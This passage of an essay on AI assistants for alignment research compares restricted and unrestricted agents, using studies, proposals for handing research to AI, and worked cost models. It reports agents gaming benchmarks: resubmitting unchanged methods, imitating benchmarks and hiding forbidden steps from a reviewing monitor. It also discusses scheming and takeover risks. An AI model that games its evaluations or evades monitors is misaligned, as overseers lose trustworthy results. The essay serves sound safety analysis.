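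The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, with results across the ten failures ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had about 14 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. In nearly every case, these methods also improved behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

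For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic uses deception as an example, where the agents' best method in each run closed 85% of the gap on average and the average human proposal closed 20%. But the agents' method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

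Even that favours the agents, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid the human participants $150 an hour.

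Human ideas didn't help the agents either. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Plans for restricted assistants often have people supply the direction and the assistant do the narrower work. For problems with a clear score, people may add less in that role than planners expect.

The study's last experiment came closest to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, while Anthropic's training has to cover many other behaviours. The experiment also didn't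 test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

### Why people could check this work cheaply

The assistant was unrestricted and all of this was agentic work, with tools and long running times, but the checking time κ was still small. In August, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Software scored them and an AI monitor read the code, so people could concentrate on the few methods that did best. Wen and colleagues say that in April they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them.

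Much of the checking happened beforehand, when people built and validated the benchmarks, and that work doesn't grow with the number of outputs. If validating the benchmarks for one failure took an expert 80 hours (an invented figure), that would be half an hour for each of the roughly 160 methods scored on them, but more than five hours per method for an assistant that produced only 15. A benchmark therefore favours the assistant that can make the most attempts.

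The assistant can also try to game it. Using a second monitor that read the agents' records after each run, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewing model. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intention to cheat, but warns that later models may not.

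Even a genuine high score may not mean that the model is safe, because some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them could need many long runs instead of half an hour. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions without a score to improve, the results were poor.

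Progress on scored problems could still be among the most valuable contributions. A weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects might let people train models to judge fuzzy tasks, which is Anthropic's stated reason for choosing the problem. One good result would then make a lot of later research easier to check. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 is a reason to doubt this, but one trial of one method isn't conclusive.

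In the April study, agents did worse when the researchers made them follow fixed steps from proposal to full experiment. When they could choose their own steps, they ran small tests first and dropped bad ideas early. This is evidence against tightly controlling an agent's workflow, though it comes from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale.

Chen and colleagues detected no drop in performance when they cut off the agents' internet access in their sycophancy experiment. The agents still had a survey of the literature, and removing that lowered their score from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each of these conditions only once. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method, and it still came close to the released model. So an agent may be able to do this kind of work in a sealed environment with a limited set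 of actions.

An assistant with no tools would have been far less useful. Its ideas might have been just as good, but a person would have had to launch each of the 1,601 experiments and report the score back. If each took 15 minutes, that would have taken about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

### Better at concepts, weaker elsewhere

Benchmarks don't help with the parts of alignment research that Carlsmith calls conceptual. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), which is about handing over nearly all safety research and strategy to AI, Greenblatt and Stastny propose a different way to get help with these parts. They want developers to make AI especially good at messy conceptual questions and at forming sound judgements without quick feedback, and to hand over the work when the AI's general ability is only slightly above the minimum needed.

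They favor staying near the minimum capability mainly because they expect more capable models to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. They think models about as able as top human experts would be enough, and such models could work more than 30 times as fast as people. If a stronger model were needed, these models could spend a long time working out whether and how to build it.

This plan is partly restrictive, since it would limit the AI's general ability, and Greenblatt and Stastny also want to avoid making the AI superhuman at anything that doesn't help much. But it would lift most restrictions on action, because the AI would run projects for months with little human involvement. Greenblatt and Stastny also consider building a large system out of AIs that each pursue only short-term tasks. This might reduce some of the danger, but they expect it to be less effective and to have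 the problems of a bureaucracy whose employees care only about their own assignments.

The plan also depends on someone having dealt with scheming separately, which the proposal mostly assumes. It aims for the AI to improve the alignment and judgement of its successors, so the first version needn't be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this can happen, but they don't know how good the first version has to be. No experiments support the argument yet.

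A reply published in July 2026 raises two objections. The first is that the skills in question are useful for much more than safety. Poor judgement and unreliability on tasks without a right answer also hold back other AI research, so fixing them would speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave less time for everything else, including attempts to negotiate a pause. Improvements also tend to spread. For example, asking a model to think step by step looked like a small trick for getting more careful answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

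The second objection is that the main obstacle to a handover is trust rather than skill. Even if a model could do excellent alignment research, people would have no good reason to trust it while models are still sycophantic and sometimes dishonest. Companies will probably make models more skilled anyway, so the reply recommends working on alignment directly.

Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that their approach might accelerate AI in general. Their best answer is that the order in which abilities arrive is what matters. A model that reaches the necessary conceptual skill while it is still bad at hidden reasoning is less dangerous than a later model with the same conceptual skill and much better hidden reasoning. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve coding before philosophy, so waiting could produce the abilities in the wrong order. This answer works only if developers can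 improve conceptual skill without improving everything else about as much, which nobody has shown they can do.

The second objection looks stronger. In the worked example, raising the unrestricted assistant's reliability from 70% to 90% increases its total from 4.0 to 20.0 a week, but only if people use unchecked outputs. A laboratory that suspects sabotage gets 8.0 from the ten outputs it checks and nothing from the other 30, so most of the benefit of greater skill would depend on trust.

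### Able enough to help, too weak to be dangerous

Some people doubt that a useful assistant can be safe at all. Rogero (2025) gives two reasons in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. First, an AI that can carry out instructions over years of research has to resolve the conflicts and ambiguities in them. If it is good at that and spends its time studying the motives of AI systems, it will also work out its own goals and where they differ from what people want. Second, if there were a level of ability at which an AI could solve alignment but not defeat humanity or design a successor that could, it would be a narrow target, and companies racing each other would probably overshoot it.

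Greenblatt replied that he wasn't relying on such a level. He agrees that an AI able to take over all safety research could seize power if it were misaligned. He hopes developers can align it well enough first, which he expects to be much easier for a system about as able as top experts than for one far beyond them. Weaker systems that people keep under control could do much of that alignment work. Another commenter pointed out that the case for using such systems doesn't require them to be unaware of their own misalignment, since people would try to get useful work out of them anyway.

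Rogero answered that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI specific goals, so he saw little reason to expect the problem to be easier with weak AIs. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "alignment". Rogero meant an AI that would pursue human values completely, even after long reflection. Greenblatt meant one that reliably does what people intend when they rely on it for safety research, which he thinks requires much less.

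The rest of the disagreement is about whether thousands of modest results would eventually solve alignment or whether it also needs a few breakthroughs of genius. One commenter compared the problem to an excavation that might be all sand, where anyone who moves some is helping, or sand on top of bedrock, which no amount of shovelling will get through.

In Anthropic's August study, agents that aren't yet good at open-ended research made models measurably less deceptive, which is evidence that limited agents can make progress on some research problems. Every problem in the study already had a benchmark, so it doesn't show whether such agents could make progress on problems without one.

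If there is bedrock, small results never amount to a solution, so adding them up to calculate net research value is misleading. But this doesn't make the unrestricted assistant the better choice. An agent able to make the breakthroughs would be the kind of system Rogero considers too dangerous to build, and he concludes that AI companies should stop. He is more open to narrow AIs, at least for enhancing human intelligence and under a treaty without large loopholes. His argument is a reason to expect less from restricted assistants, and a stronger reason not to replace them with powerful agents.

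### When there isn't enough time

Restricted assistants might be safe and useful but still too slow. Suppose the remaining alignment research would take today's researchers 25 years, and a laboratory has three months before a less careful rival builds something dangerous. To finish in time, the laboratory would need to work a hundred times as fast as today's researchers.

Checking limits how much AI can speed up research. Let v be the time people need to check a piece of research, as a share of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. If they check everything, even an AI that works instantly can't make research more than 1/v times as fast. If v is a tenth, the limit is tenfold, and 25 years of research would still take at least two and a half years. To fit it into three months, people could spend only about two and a half working days checking what would have taken them a year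 to produce.

This limit is a serious problem for slow, safe help, but it also applies to the unrestricted assistant. If people check all its work, and checking takes a tenth of the time, they also finish in two and a half years. A laboratory in a hurry gains from a more powerful agent only if it stops checking most of the agent's work. The time argument is therefore mainly an argument for trusting AI without checks, and it gives no reason to think the AI has earned that trust.

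Greenblatt and Stastny accept this consequence. If developers are very short of time and can't get more, they think handing over to AI almost completely is probably the best strategy left. They imagine thousands or even hundreds of thousands of AI copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. But they say that rushing this "poses huge risks" and that getting more time for safety work would be far better. They also don't see speed as a reason to choose a stronger model. A model that works 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 saves little time if people first need several months to make the handover safe.

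The available time can also change. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted only weeks, and turning three months into two and a half years would take an agreement between rivals or action by governments. But a laboratory that hands over early to a scheming AI loses the chance that such an agreement is reached or that its rival has a setback.

The 25 years are also a guess, like any estimate of how much research remains. If the real figure were five years, a tenfold speed-up would cut it to six months. A restricted assistant that was much easier to check could cut it to three months, if v fell to a twentieth and the assistant could do all the kinds of work required.

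### A few outputs worth fifty times as much

The worked example can show how rare a valuable contribution could be and still decide the comparison. Suppose a share f of the unrestricted assistant's outputs concern questions so important that a correct answer is worth 50 instead of 1. The restricted assistant never produces one. Everything else stays as before, so a wrong output still does 5 units of damage. The average value of a checked output from the unrestricted assistant is then

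0.7 × (1 + 49f) − 0.3 = 0.4 + 34.3f.

With ten checked outputs a week, the unrestricted assistant's total is 4.0 + 343f. This exceeds the restricted assistant's 9.4 once f is above about 1.6%, or roughly one output in 64. At f = 2%, the unrestricted assistant's total is 10.9.

That assumes reviewers pick ten of the 40 outputs at random, so they miss three quarters of the important ones. If they can tell from the title which outputs are important, they can check those first. At f = 2%, an average week has 0.8 important outputs. Each is worth 34.7 after a check, and the 9.2 ordinary outputs that reviewers still have time for are worth 0.4 each, for a total of about 31. The unrestricted assistant then has the higher net value as long as f exceeds about 0.4%, or about one important output every six weeks.

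Slow checks hardly matter at these values. If a reviewer needed 40 hours instead of 4 to check each important output, the total would still be about 29, because almost all of the laboratory's gain comes from those few outputs.

Missed errors matter much more. A result that could be worth 50 is likely to be one that people act on, and it may do a lot of harm if it is wrong. Suppose that a wrong one does 250 units of damage, which keeps the original ratio of harm to benefit, and that reviewers catch only half of the wrong ones because the subject is so difficult. Each important output is then worth

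0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 250 = −2.5.

The laboratory does better if it ignores these outputs. The unrestricted assistant then returns to 4.0 a week, and the restricted one is ahead again. If reviewers can identify the important outputs in advance, the unrestricted assistant needs a detection rate of about 63% on those outputs to come out ahead at f = 2%.

The laboratory's next step depends on why reviewers miss the errors. If they are short of time, and the chance of missing an error halves with every 4 hours spent checking, a 12-hour check catches 87.5% of wrong outputs and raises the week's total to about 23.5. If reviewers miss errors because everyone in the field shares a mistaken assumption, a longer check won't help, and the important outputs are still not worth the risk.

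The example also assumes that restriction removes every important result. If important results instead made up a share f/2 of the restricted assistant's outputs, its reviewers would see all of them, since they check every output. If reviewers chose which unrestricted outputs to check at random, and a wrong result again counted as a loss of 5, the unrestricted assistant would need an f of about 6.3%, up from 1.6%, to have the higher net value. Nobody has measured how often either kind of assistant produces important results, so the choice between them may depend on a difference of a few percentage points in a number that people can only guess.

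### Different assistants for different tasks

A laboratory can make different choices for different kinds of research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for example, falls between benchmarks and philosophy. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes one researcher's attempt to split a network's parameters into parts people can understand. The researcher spent most of the time running experiments with different settings, looking at the results and trying again, and estimated that better tools for today's models could make this three to five times as fast, even if the models never produced a great idea of their own.

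Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, where experiments took hours and the measurements were harder to interpret. The team also planned to have a person check each agent's results after only a few rounds, since longer runs would go off track. A cap on task length would therefore do little harm here. These are one person's estimates, but they are consistent with Anthropic's studies, where agents did best with quick experiments and clear scores.

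The direct evidence on conceptual work is limited and old. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, a 2024 essay, reports that language models were a real help with programming but produced "garbage" on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, where they mostly agreed with the user and repeated the user's points. The essay recommends AI that works with a researcher, asking questions and learning from detailed corrections, over AI that works alone and returns a finished product. Models have improved enormously since then, though Greenblatt made a similar complaint in 2026, that they barely seemed to try on such tasks. A model in conversation with a researcher doesn't need many tools, so restricting its actions would take away little.

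The table applies this reasoning to eight kinds of alignment work. Only the second row is based on experiments in which agents did the task at length, and those experiments included no restricted assistant for comparison.

| Task | Assistant the reasoning favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Unrestricted, since the same tests work on anyone's code | Moderate, but from ordinary software: Demirer and colleagues found more releases with the full set of tools |
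| Improving a score on an alignment benchmark | An agent free to experiment, inside a sealed environment with hidden tests | Fairly strong for small models: Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |
| Running interpretability experiments | An agent that stops for review after a few rounds | Weak: one researcher's estimates in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* |
| Red teaming | Unrestricted for finding misbehaviour; neither for showing that there is none | Argument only: transcripts can prove a failure, but Bowkis and colleagues note how much depends on what the agent chose to test |
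| Looking for errors in research | A capable model with a narrow job, without tools if sabotage is a concern | Moderate: planted-error tests by Biswas and colleagues, though not on alignment papers |
| Open-ended empirical projects | An agent with a cap on task length | Weak: two failed projects in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and no test of whether a cap would have helped |
| Developing conceptual arguments | Restricted in action, because tools add little; neither makes the argument easier to judge | Weak: personal experience in *LLMs for Alignment Research* and from Greenblatt |
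| Judging whether a new model is scheming | Neither as the judge; a restricted assistant for separate pieces of evidence | Argument only: Bowkis and colleagues on shared assumptions and flawed human judgement |
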